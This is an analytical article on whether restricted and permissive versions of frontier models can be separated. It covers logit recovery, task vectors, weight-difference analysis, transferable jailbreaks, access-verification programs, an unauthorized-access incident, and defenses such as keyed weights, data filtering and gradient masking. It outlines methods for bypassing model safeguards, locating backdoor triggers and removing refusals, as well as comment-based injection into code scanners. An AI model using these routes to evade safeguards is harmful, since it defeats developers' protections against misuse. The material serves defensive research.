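Most of these comparisons require numbers that a chat window doesn't show. Emulated disalignment requires the probabilities that two models assign to every token in their shared vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues didn't test it on closed models, and asked whether the few token probabilities that some companies reveal would be enough.

Companies differ in whether they reveal token probabilities. The references in *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) list GPT-5 and Anthropic's API as giving none, and Gemini as giving those of the 20 most likely tokens. However, a user reported in a post about *GPT-5.1/5.2* on OpenAI's developer forum that both models gave probabilities with reasoning switched off. Another post, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support them. On OpenRouter, a service that passes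 requests on to many providers, 164 of 710 working model endpoints (23%) returned probabilities when *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) surveyed them.

Withholding the probabilities does not always keep them secret. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, found that if an API lets users make chosen tokens more or less likely, those users may be able to work out the probabilities from the text alone. A company that wants to prevent this has to restrict that setting too.

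An attacker can also estimate probabilities by sending the same request many times and counting how often each word appears. In the example with three words, a thousand requests to the restricted version would produce about 60 answers beginning with "Sure". But this gives the probabilities for only the first word, and the attacker would need to repeat it for each later word. A provider would also easily notice the same harmful request sent a thousand times. Returning only text therefore removes most of what an attacker could gain from comparing outputs.

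### Subtracting the weights

If somebody has both sets of weights, they can subtract one from the other. Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, call the result a task vector:

τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(original),

where θ stands for all the weights of a model. If three weights are (2, 5, 1) before fine-tuning and (2, 3, 1) after it, then τ is (0, −2, 0). Adding τ to the original weights produces the fine-tuned model. People can also subtract τ to weaken what the fine-tuning taught, add several task vectors together, or multiply one by a number to change its strength.

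An attacker with both versions can subtract the restricted model's weights from the permissive model's to get a task vector. Adding that vector to the restricted model recreates the permissive one, which the attacker already has, so the vector helps only if it also works on another model. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) cites work in which researchers transferred the effects of instruction training to a different model with the same architecture. An attacker with an old pair might therefore try its task vector on a newer restricted model, though a method that transfers instruction training may not transfer the removal of refusals.

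Subtracting one version's weights from the other's can also show what a developer changed. Zhong and Raghunathan found the directions in which the weight difference in each layer changes that layer's output most. They then checked whether a model's activations pointed unusually far along these directions. On three models whose developers had tried to remove knowledge of certain subjects, this check flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about those subjects. They partly restored one model's hazardous knowledge by changing its activations along these directions. The same method bypassed the safeguards of another model, which had been trained to resist jailbreaks, 82% of the time.

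Zhong and Raghunathan also repeated their detection method using only the fine-tuned model's weights, without subtracting the original's. This worked perfectly for some models and hardly better than chance for others. So having the original weights makes the method more reliable, but an attacker can sometimes do without them.

Defenders benefit as well, since the method caught up to 100% of attempts to use a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model drop its safeguards, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary requests. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports finding triggers in a fine-tuned model's weights with the help of the base model and clean fine-tunes of it. It also cites a warning that in models with spare capacity, such changes may be hidden well enough to defeat weight analysis. A secret mode prompt works much like a backdoor trigger, so a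 method for reading triggers might also expose the prompt. Anyone releasing a model with a secret mode should assume that people will look for it in the weights.

### How much the difference reveals

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested how easily someone could work out what a model had been fine-tuned on. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of random web text and averaged the differences between their activations on the first five tokens. They then translated these averages into words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "culinary", even though the text had nothing to do with food. They also added the averages to the fine-tuned model's activations to exaggerate what it had learned.

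They then had an AI agent based on GPT-5 identify the purpose of 33 fine-tuned models, which ranged from one to 32 billion weights. Every agent could send its questions to both the original and the fine-tuned model:

| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Found the broad purpose | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat with both models | 50 | 39% | 1% |
| Activation differences | None | 82% | 24% |
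| Activation differences and chat with both | 5 | 91% | 30% |

The chat-only agent did far worse, even though it had both versions and ten times as many questions. Chat access to both versions therefore helps much less than access to their weights, at least for finding out what the training was about.

But the traces were clear only after narrow fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. Adding unrelated text to the narrow training data also hid most of the evidence. With equal amounts of both, no agent reliably identified even the broad purpose. However, some models then learned the intended facts less well.

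If a developer makes a permissive version by training only on cybersecurity requests, comparing its weights with the restricted version's might reveal what the training was about. Mixing in general data might prevent this. The consequences for misuse are limited either way, because an attacker would already expect a company's cyber model to have been trained on cybersecurity, and someone with both sets of weights can run the permissive model without understanding how it differs.

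### Practising on a related model

An attacker can also develop an attack on a related model they control and then use it on the restricted model, which may receive only the finished attempt. This works even if the restricted model returns nothing but text.

Researchers first demonstrated the danger with image classifiers. Companies often copied the early layers of a public network, which turn an image into useful features, and trained only the last layers for their own purpose. In *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) slightly altered a photograph so that its activations in the copied layers resembled those of another photograph. If the activations match exactly, the last layers receive the same input for both photographs and must give the same answer, whatever the company trained them to do.

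| Task | Layers copied unchanged | Altered images classified as the chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% |
| Flowers | None of 50 | 1.1% |

The flower classifier began as a copy of the public network, but its developers then retrained every layer. The tasks also differed in other ways, so copying may not explain the whole pattern. Still, attacks aimed at the public model's final answer rather than the shared layers fooled the private classifiers less than 0.3% of the time. An attack's success depends on whether it targets something the two models have in common.

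A fine-tuned language model seems to have more in common with its original than the flower result would suggest. In *One Leak Away* (Tan, Wen and colleagues, 2025), the attacker has a public chat model and wants to jailbreak private models that others have fine-tuned from it. The researchers fine-tuned each of eight public models on five ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and coding. Their best method, which never queried the private model, produced prompts that worked on both the public model and the private one 62.6% to 89.0% of the time, depending on the model family. Most methods that didn't use the public model did far worse.

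However, none of those private models had received new safety training, so a restricted version that its developer had trained specifically to refuse more might resist better. The models were also small, with at most 13 billion weights.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, offer an explanation for why such attacks carry over. They tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represents harmless prompts. For each prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then calculated

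similarity = (neighbours on both lists) / (neighbours on either list).

If two models' lists share 50 prompts, for instance, the similarity is 50/150, or 0.33. Whenever two models were highly similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was a good predictor of whether it would work on the other. Some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so different representations did not guarantee safety.

Angell and colleagues then tested whether similarity between models makes jailbreaks transfer better. They trained one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. This raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42 in one pair, and in all three pairs tested, jailbreaks from the imitating model then worked better on the model it had imitated. Imitating a smaller or larger model from the same family changed little, presumably because the two were already similar.

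An attacker can therefore build a practice model using only text from the restricted version. A provider might notice 52,000 requests from one account, and Anthropic has classifiers for large-scale copying. But the requests look harmless, so a filter for harmful content would not stop them.

Practising jailbreaks on the permissive version sometimes doesn't help an attacker much, because that version refuses too little. Mythos doesn't have Fable's filters, so a jailbreak that works on Mythos may fail on Fable at the first request. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue would be more useful to an attacker, because an approved defender who uses Sol without its filters can learn which requests the model itself refuses and which only the filters stop. They could then try to get past the model's refusals without triggering a filter, although OpenAI knows who they are.

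Angell and colleagues conclude that developers should put more effort into safeguards outside the model. This follows from their results, because an attacker who imitates the model's answers has not copied a separate classifier.

### What the second version adds

How much the second version helps depends on what the attacker already has:

| Use of the second version | What the attacker needs | If the services return only text | If the attacker already has the restricted weights |
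|---|---|---|---|
| Compare token probabilities | Probabilities from both models | Mostly prevented | May avoid some training |
| Subtract weights or activations | Both sets of weights | Prevented | Helps locate what the developer changed or removed |
| Practise an attack | A related model to work on | Still possible | Unnecessary, since the attacker can practise on the restricted model itself |

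An attacker can already remove the restricted version's refusals with little effort by fine-tuning its weights. A second set of weights saves little of that effort, and if it is the permissive version, the attacker can just use it. An attacker would most plausibly need both versions to get a capability that the restricted version truly lacks and the permissive one has only partly learned, as in the deletion experiments.

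When customers only get text from OpenAI or Anthropic, the main remaining risk is that an attacker practises on a related model. None of these studies measured how much having both versions of a commercial model increases that risk. They used open models or image classifiers, and most of their pairs didn't differ in the way that restricted and permissive products do. OpenAI could measure the increase by giving one team of testers GPT-5.6 Sol and an equally skilled team both Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, then comparing how long each team took to jailbreak Sol.

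## How do people get the permissive version without attacking the model?

People usually get Claude Mythos or GPT-5.6-Cyber by applying for it. OpenAI and Anthropic approve customers who can show that they do legitimate security work, and Anthropic has a similar programme for biology. An account, a contract and a server that checks the login then separate the permissive version from the restricted one. Somebody with no legitimate reason can try to get access by lying on the application, using an approved person's login or finding a server that lets them in by mistake. These methods require no knowledge of language models, and making the model harder to jailbreak doesn't prevent them.

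### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to prove more about themselves, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Individuals must pass a government ID check. Since 1 September they have also needed a hardware-backed passkey, which ties the login to a physical device, so a stolen password is not enough. Members without this kind of passkey can still use ChatGPT but lose the extra access, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains.

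The programme is now called Daybreak Trusted Access and has Blue and Red tiers. OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security skills and the work they plan to do, and it warns that buying a contract doesn't guarantee approval. Even after approval, the reduced refusals are off by default. An administrator has to enable them for particular employees or projects, so most of the company's staff can go on using the restricted version.

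Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and on older general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Daybreak Red. Only businesses can apply for Red, and they need a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. So an independent researcher who passes every check open to individuals normally can't get a permissive version of OpenAI's best model.

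### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic is more generous to individuals. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which the company updated on 6 October 2026, all three tiers include Mythos 5.1 and 5.2:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it covers | Users per organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | No default limit |
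| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 |

An individual who wants Defense Access needs a paid plan, a passport or similar photo ID, possibly a live selfie, and a description of their security work. Anthropic aims to answer within two days. For an honest defender, applying is far easier than any known attack on Fable, though Defense Access doesn't cover writing exploits. All tiers forbid some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, and approved users may still run into mistaken blocks.

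Red Team Access requires more evidence. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services and employ at least two testers with offensive security certificates. It must also supply a recent client reference, test report or statement of work. A criminal would struggle to fake all of this, and could download an uncensored open model in an afternoon instead. Trouble is more likely to come from a real firm with one dishonest or careless employee. Anthropic requires background checks for the two higher tiers, but the organisation seeking access attests that it carries them out.

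Anthropic also limits the damage from stolen logins. An API key is a string that a customer's software sends to identify itself, and like a magic token, it works for anyone who has a copy. Defense Access customers must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December they won't be able to use long-lived keys at all. A leaked key therefore expires within a week, whereas replacing a leaked magic token requires retraining the model.

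Approval for security work doesn't loosen the biology safeguards. Researchers need a separate program for that, the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic developed with the US government. IntuitionLabs (2026), a consultancy, described the program as invite-only in September, but researchers can now apply, according to Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

### Data retention

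A reviewer can check an applicant's passport and company registration but can't know what the applicant will do later, so Anthropic also requires a record of what customers do. The 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models, including Fable, applies by default wherever a customer uses them. On Amazon's and Google's own AI platforms, the stored prompts and answers stay in the cloud provider's environment. The API rejects requests from customers who have switched retention off without permission.

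Anthropic stores the conversations because some misuse shows up only across many requests, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one works, or spread an extortion campaign over weeks of ordinary-looking work. Automated systems search the stored conversations for such patterns. Anthropic's staff can't read them by default, and a small group of approved reviewers gets access only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter. The rules call for deletion after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise or Anthropic's systems have flagged the data, and Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years, according to its *API and data retention*.

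Retention lets Anthropic catch people only after they have used the model. Someone who gets a working exploit on the first day still has it when Anthropic closes the account on the second. Misuse is also harder to spot in the permissive version than in the restricted one, because an approved penetration tester's normal work looks like an attack. Its legality depends on whether the target's owner agreed to it, and the conversation may not contain reliable evidence of that.

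In September, after business customers objected, Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* overstates the change, since 30-day retention is still the default. Eligible companies can get a temporary exemption, which is meant for using Fable in their own internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. Exempt companies can also use the Cyber Verification Program without retention for internal work.

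The Cyber Verification Program requires by default that Anthropic's reviewers be able to look at flagged conversations. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, doesn't yet allow this, so for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers who are exempt from data retention. Anthropic presumably trusts these companies more than most.

OpenAI has the same difficulty with customers whose traffic it can't see. When it introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, it warned that it might limit access for customers who have zero data retention or use the model through another company's platform, Botcrawl reported. Daybreak approval still doesn't include zero data retention.

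In August OpenAI began testing Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related conversations without retaining customers' data and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Customers must set up this system before they can use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention. It should reassure companies with confidential data, but the narrow signal also gives OpenAI less information for deciding whether an apparent attack was an authorised test.

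### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026, a small group appears to have gained access to Claude Mythos Preview without attacking the model. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had got in on the day Anthropic announced the model and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. It also saw screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

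Bloomberg reported that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. The group guessed where Mythos was located from what it had learned about Anthropic's past practices through an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI training start-up (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Bloomberg's source said the group had used Mythos only for harmless tasks and not for cyberattacks.

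Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It said it had no evidence that the activity went beyond that environment or affected its own systems. Its statement did not cover how the group got in or what it did with the model. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) summarised the case on 22 April, when Anthropic was still investigating. The live demonstration is good evidence that the group had access. The group's claim that it did nothing harmful is less reliable, because people who have got into a restricted system have an obvious reason to say so.

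At the time, Mythos Preview had no restricted public version that the group could have jailbroken or retrained. Keeping the public on weaker models didn't stop the group, because it didn't need to attack any of them. If its members really did stick to harmless tasks, a monitor that looks for attacks would have had little to flag, so to catch them Anthropic would have had to notice that the wrong people were using the model.

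David Lindner, Contrast Security's chief information security officer, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, and that a leak "was bound to happen". He also concluded that China must already have got in. That doesn't follow, because this group included an insider. A government could recruit one, but the incident is not evidence that any government did.

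The group also got much less than a thief who copies the weights and can then use the model indefinitely. The group could use Mythos Preview only through Anthropic's servers, so Anthropic could cut it off by closing the route it had used.

### More customers, more chances of a leak

Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Suppose that each of 150 organisations has a 1% chance of leaking access in a given year, and that the leaks are independent. The chance of at least one leak is then

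1 − 0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78,

or about 78%. With 40 organisations it would be about 33%.

The 1% is an assumption. If the true figure were 0.1%, the chance that at least one of 150 organisations leaks in a year would fall to about 14%. Leaks are also unlikely to be fully independent, since several organisations may use the same contractor. If each organisation's own risk stays the same, such shared weaknesses make both a year with no leaks and several leaks at once more likely.

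The calculation also counts every leak equally, whether an employee lets a friend try Mythos for an evening or a gang uses it for months. Short-lived keys, seat limits and retention mostly reduce how much an outsider can do with a leak, so a company that uses them well could have many leaks but little harm. The caps of 75 and 25 users make sense because they limit the number of people who can make a mistake.

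### Products that run on the permissive version

Customers can also get some of the permissive version's work without an account for it. Claude Security, Anthropic's code scanner for enterprise customers, began using Mythos 5 on 21 August, later moved to Mythos 5.1 and now runs on Mythos 5.2. The customer selects a code repository, and the product returns a list of flaws, each with a standard category, ratings for confidence and severity, and a suggested fix. If the customer then asks Claude to help apply a fix, the request goes to a model the customer already has access to, which need not be Mythos.

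Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a malicious user has direct access to the model and can steer it. Someone who can receive only a patch or an alert can't ask for an exploit or keep rewording a refused request. The argument is sensible because most of the jailbreaks in earlier sections require an attacker to write prompts freely and read the answers, and Claude Security allows neither.

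But a list of flaws is useful to attackers too. Anthropic says the product scans code that the customer owns, but doesn't explain in its announcement how it checks ownership, and anyone can copy open-source code. A dishonest customer could scan a widely used program, learn where it is weak and write the exploit with another model. Claude Security adds less to this risk than it did in August, because all Fable users have been able to use Fable to look for flaws in source code since version 5.1.

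The customer also still supplies text to Mythos, because code can contain comments in plain English. A comment could include instructions to the model, which could respond to a limited extent through the fix it suggests. Anthropic says that it and its partners have measures to verify that the model stays within its intended scope, but the announcement includes no test results.

Other companies can build on Mythos, under rules that depend on how much their customers control. A security firm can run Mythos for clients if it gets separate approval, its own staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The firm must also make sure that each client is entitled to have the target tested. Anthropic accepts applications for defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output, if data retention is on. It doesn't yet accept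 products that let customers prompt the model, because anyone who bought one would get much the same access as an approved user. OpenAI doesn't let Daybreak members use their access in products for customers, and runs a separate partner programme for that.

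## Can the versions be built so that one does not lead to the other?

Claude Fable relies on filters and GPT-5.6 Sol mainly on refusal training, but both models still have most of the restricted capability in their weights. Several research groups are trying to build a restricted version that lacks the capability. With such a version, a user who got past every filter and removed every refusal would still have to teach the model the missing subject or obtain the part of the model that contains it.

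### A key that rearranges the weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Tiered Language Model, a way to publish both versions in one file. Anyone who downloads the weights gets the public version. Approved users also get a secret key, which lists pairs of positions in the network. Swapping the weights within each pair, about 5% of all the weights, turns the public version into the version with the private knowledge.

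In password-locked models the secret is part of the prompt, and a little training can often bring out the locked ability without the password. Here the key changes the calculation itself by swapping units between layers. These units are neurons, whose outputs a layer adds together, and attention heads, which gather information from earlier words. Swapping two neurons within a layer would change nothing, because the sum would be the same.

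A developer can't add such a key to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues made random swaps of this kind in 5% of Qwen3-8B, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. They therefore pretrain both arrangements together, on the same public text. Call the weights that the key moves S and all the others R. The gradient ∇L shows how a small change in each weight would affect the prediction error L, and training moves the weights in the opposite direction. If L_pub is the public arrangement's error and L_key the keyed arrangement's, the two rules are

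change in S ∝ −∇L_key

change in R ∝ −(½∇L_pub + ½∇L_key).

Under the first rule, only the keyed arrangement's errors update S. Because S is never adjusted to improve the public arrangement, that arrangement comes to depend mainly on R, and later changes to S affect it less.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze R and train S on the private material, using only the keyed arrangement. The public arrangement still contains S, in different positions, so its behaviour could drift. To limit this, they minimise

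L = L_private + β · KL(public model before ‖ public model now),

with β set to 0.1. The KL term is the divergence that Qi and colleagues used to compare chat models with their base models. If the public arrangement used to split its prediction evenly between two words and now gives one of them 90%, the term is about 0.51, which adds 0.051 to the total.

El Feghali and colleagues built models with 180 million and 650 million weights. They taught the smaller one 400 biographies of invented people, each with an age, profession, hobby and salary. It recalled every fact with the key, but none without it at any point in training. The larger model learned Spanish and, in a separate experiment, to follow instructions. An automatic judge chose the keyed arrangement's answers more than 85% of the time and the public one's about 15% of the time. The public arrangement's English did not get worse.

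The method can also produce more than two versions. The researchers gave one small model three keys and taught it German, Turkish and Spanish in turn, so that each new key added a language to the previous ones.

Training need not take much more computation than usual. Using the keyed arrangement in only every twentieth pretraining step adds about 5% to the computation. The public arrangement also needs about 6% more steps to match an ordinary model. Stored as compactly as possible, the key would take about 6 kilobytes for the smaller model and an estimated 266 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion weights.

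### How well the key resists attack

The researchers tried three attacks on the model that had memorised the biographies. In the first, the attacker had half of the biographies and trained the public arrangement on them. It learned that half perfectly but recalled nothing from the other half, just like a model that had never seen any of the biographies.

This is good evidence that the facts are not simply suppressed in the public arrangement. It is weaker evidence about skills, because all three attacks used the biographies. One invented person's salary reveals nothing about another's, whereas a single correct program can be enough to bring out a password-locked model's hidden ability. A better test for skills would be to train the public arrangement on a little Spanish and see whether it learns faster than a model that has never been taught any.

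In the second attack, the attacker has part of the key. Recall stayed near zero until the attacker had more than 90% of the swaps, and then rose steeply. An attacker who guessed a few swaps correctly would therefore be unable to tell from recall that the guesses were right.

The third attack looks for traces of the private training in the weights. Neurons that the key moves tend to have smaller weights than the others. An attacker who knew how many units to look for, and how the key groups them, could identify about 54% of them correctly. This leaves the harder problem of working out which unit swaps with which. The number of possible keys with k swaps among N units is

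N! / ((N − 2k)! · 2ᵏ · k!).

In a toy model with 100 neurons, there are about 16 quadrillion ways to choose 5 swaps. An attacker who knows which ten neurons are involved has only 945 pairings to try. In the real model, which has 180 million weights, knowing which neurons are swapped is not enough for trial and error, because there are 878 swaps and the number of ways to pair those neurons has more than 2,000 digits.

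But trial and error is the crudest attack. El Feghali and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try a structured search for the key or analyze activations, and that they have no proof of security. They also tested only harmless stand-ins for dangerous skills, in models thousands of times smaller than one with a trillion weights. These experiments come nowhere near establishing that open models can be "without risks", as the paper's title puts it.

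A leaked key would be worse than most of the leaks described so far, because it would unlock every downloaded copy of the weights, and the developer can't change which key those copies accept. A company that runs a model on its own server can block a leaked magic token or close a customer's account. The developer of a published Tiered Language Model could only release new weights with a new key, and anyone with the old key could still unlock the old weights. All approved users at a given level also share the same key, so a leaked copy would not identify who leaked it.

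The key also protects only what the public arrangement never learned. If the public pretraining text contains dangerous biology, the public arrangement will learn it too. A developer would therefore have to filter that text first, and filtering can separate two versions even without a key.

### Leaving the material out

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how well filtering works by pretraining several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. A language model drew up a list of terms from about 24,000 scientific papers relevant to biological threats, and any training document with at least two of these terms counted as suspect. The strictest filter dropped every suspect document, about 8% of the main training data. A milder one passed suspect documents in the last stage of training to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less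 than 1% of the computation needed for training.

The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but knew far less about the filtered subject. A model can score 46% on WMDP, the usual multiple-choice test of that subject, just by choosing the longest answer. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

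The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing biology with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two graphics cards. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, the defence that scrambles a model's internal states on harmful subjects.

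Ten thousand steps is not much for a determined attacker. The post on the Effective Altruism Forum put the computing cost at about $200, and O'Brien and colleagues agree that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make, and they contain only fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Assembling more dangerous data would take expertise that an attack on refusals doesn't require.

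*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filtered models' advantage under retraining can disappear or reverse, depending on how the same model's weights are written. The paper's runs were far shorter than 10,000 steps, so some of the full resistance may be real. But a developer should not treat slow retraining in one test as a guarantee.

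### When the user supplies the facts

A filtered model can still use information that a user puts in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even then, so the two defences complement each other. However, no model withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied abstracts.

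O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who already has the right paper may not need a model to read it for them. This is a fair defence of filtering for a small model that can do little more than find an answer in a paragraph. A much stronger model could combine many papers and work out what is missing from them, so filtering the same material would probably be less effective.

This weakness could be useful to a company that keeps its weights on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a provider could train a model that lacks dual-use knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only when it serves trusted users. The permissive version would then be the restricted one plus the database. Jailbreaking the restricted version would not give a user access to the database, and the provider could cut off a customer's access at any time. The researchers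 did not test this idea. It should work best for knowledge that fits into documents, and less well for a skill such as writing exploits.

### What filters miss and what they take with them

Filters can miss material they should remove and flag material that is harmless. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the documents it should, but 56% of those it flags are harmless. This is partly because filters usually keep or drop whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted words often occur in otherwise harmless documents, so dropping the whole document wastes good data. Filtering individual tokens is more precise, and *DETER* (2026) cites evidence that this approach works better as models grow. *DETER* itself explores training against the excluded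 material at intervals during pretraining, so that the model is harder to teach the subject later.

Filtering also works better for knowledge than for behaviour. Two groups that filtered out toxic and harmful text found their models were sometimes easier to attack afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts from a few documents to answer a virology question, but can pick up rudeness or a willingness to comply almost anywhere. Similarly, cybersecurity skills may be harder to remove than biology knowledge because ordinary programming teaches so much of them.

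A company that also wants to sell a permissive version needs a second model whose training data includes the missing material. Pretraining twice is expensive. Gradient routing is an attempt to get both versions from a single run.

### Confining the material to removable weights

Normally every training example can change every weight. In gradient routing, the developer decides which weights each example may change. In its simplest form, the update is

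change in weights = −η · m · ∇L,

where η sets the size of the step and m is 1 for weights that the example may change and 0 for the rest. Suppose a model has three weights, of which the third is removable, and a virology article gives the gradient (0.2, −0.1, 0.4). With the mask (0, 0, 1) and a step size of 0.1, the change is (0, 0, −0.04). The first two weights learn nothing from the article. After training, the developer sets the third weight to zero for the restricted version and keeps it for the permissive one.

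Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In a model with 700 million weights, they confined learning on 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small part of the network and then deleted that part. At first the deletion raised the model's error on all text, and more on general text than on virology. A little training on general text repaired most of the damage. After the researchers then retrained the model on two virology examples, its error on virology was still 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 on general text.

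The difference is real but small, and two examples are a very weak attack. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, the researchers tried to remove stories about forests. When they had labelled every forest story, gradient routing resisted retraining no better than ordinary unlearning, once they allowed for the general damage to the model, but when they had labelled only some, it did better than even filtering.

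Once the removable weights have learned to handle a subject, they also contribute most to the model's predictions on unlabelled text about it. The other weights then have fewer errors to correct, so they learn less from that text. Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. Filtering lacks this protection, because the whole network learns from any document the filter misses.

Shilov and colleagues improved the method and called it selective gradient masking. Training on text labelled as dangerous changes only the removable weights. During training on text labelled as safe, the removable weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. Text with neither label trains the whole network as usual.

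Researchers measured absorption in a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the subject to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, had no label. After they deleted the removable weights, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabeled text. Less Spanish leaked into the remaining weights as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights.

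They then trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and removed biology. The table shows how much retraining each model needed before it was as good at biology as a model trained on everything:

| How the developer removed biology | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning, after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filter for biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
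| Filter for biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

By this measure, masking removed the biology about as completely as never training the model on the articles. Unlike the stricter filter, masking also let the model learn from articles on medicine and chemistry. Some of the masked model's resistance may come from being slightly worse in general, since it needed 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same quality on other subjects. Shilov and colleagues could not test dangerous abilities directly, because models this small have none worth measuring. They expect that the masked model, like filtered models, would still use facts supplied in a prompt.

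### One run, many versions

A company with several kinds of approved customer needs more than two versions. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a core that is always on and a small module for each sensitive subject. Text about a sensitive subject always trains that subject's module and only sometimes trains the core. The company then switches on the modules each customer is allowed to use. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible versions (2⁴).

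Roland and colleagues used virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. They scored each model on each subject by the fraction of an ordinary model's training that would produce the same prediction error. A score of 0.6 means the model is as good at the subject as the ordinary model was 60% of the way through training. Retained subjects should score near 1 and removed ones as low as possible.

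When the researchers labelled all of the data, the modules did about as well as separate filtered models on both counts, but training five filtered models took five times as much computation. When they labelled only half of the data, scores on the removed subjects were 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, which again suggests absorption.

LoRA adapters also did surprisingly well. The researchers trained the core on filtered data and then taught each sensitive subject to a separate adapter. The adapters performed as well as the modules when the labels were complete and the customer needed only one subject, but performance generally fell when several adapters were combined. Adapters might therefore be enough for a company that has fully labelled data and sells few combinations of subjects, and they are much easier to add to existing systems.

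The researchers repeated the comparison with models ranging from 50 million to 5 billion weights. Removal became more effective as the models grew. But the retraining attack used only about half a million tokens per subject at every size, a fraction of 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Larger models train on more data, so the same attack is relatively weaker against them, which probably explains part of why removal withstood the attack better in larger models. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would blur the boundary between the core and the modules.

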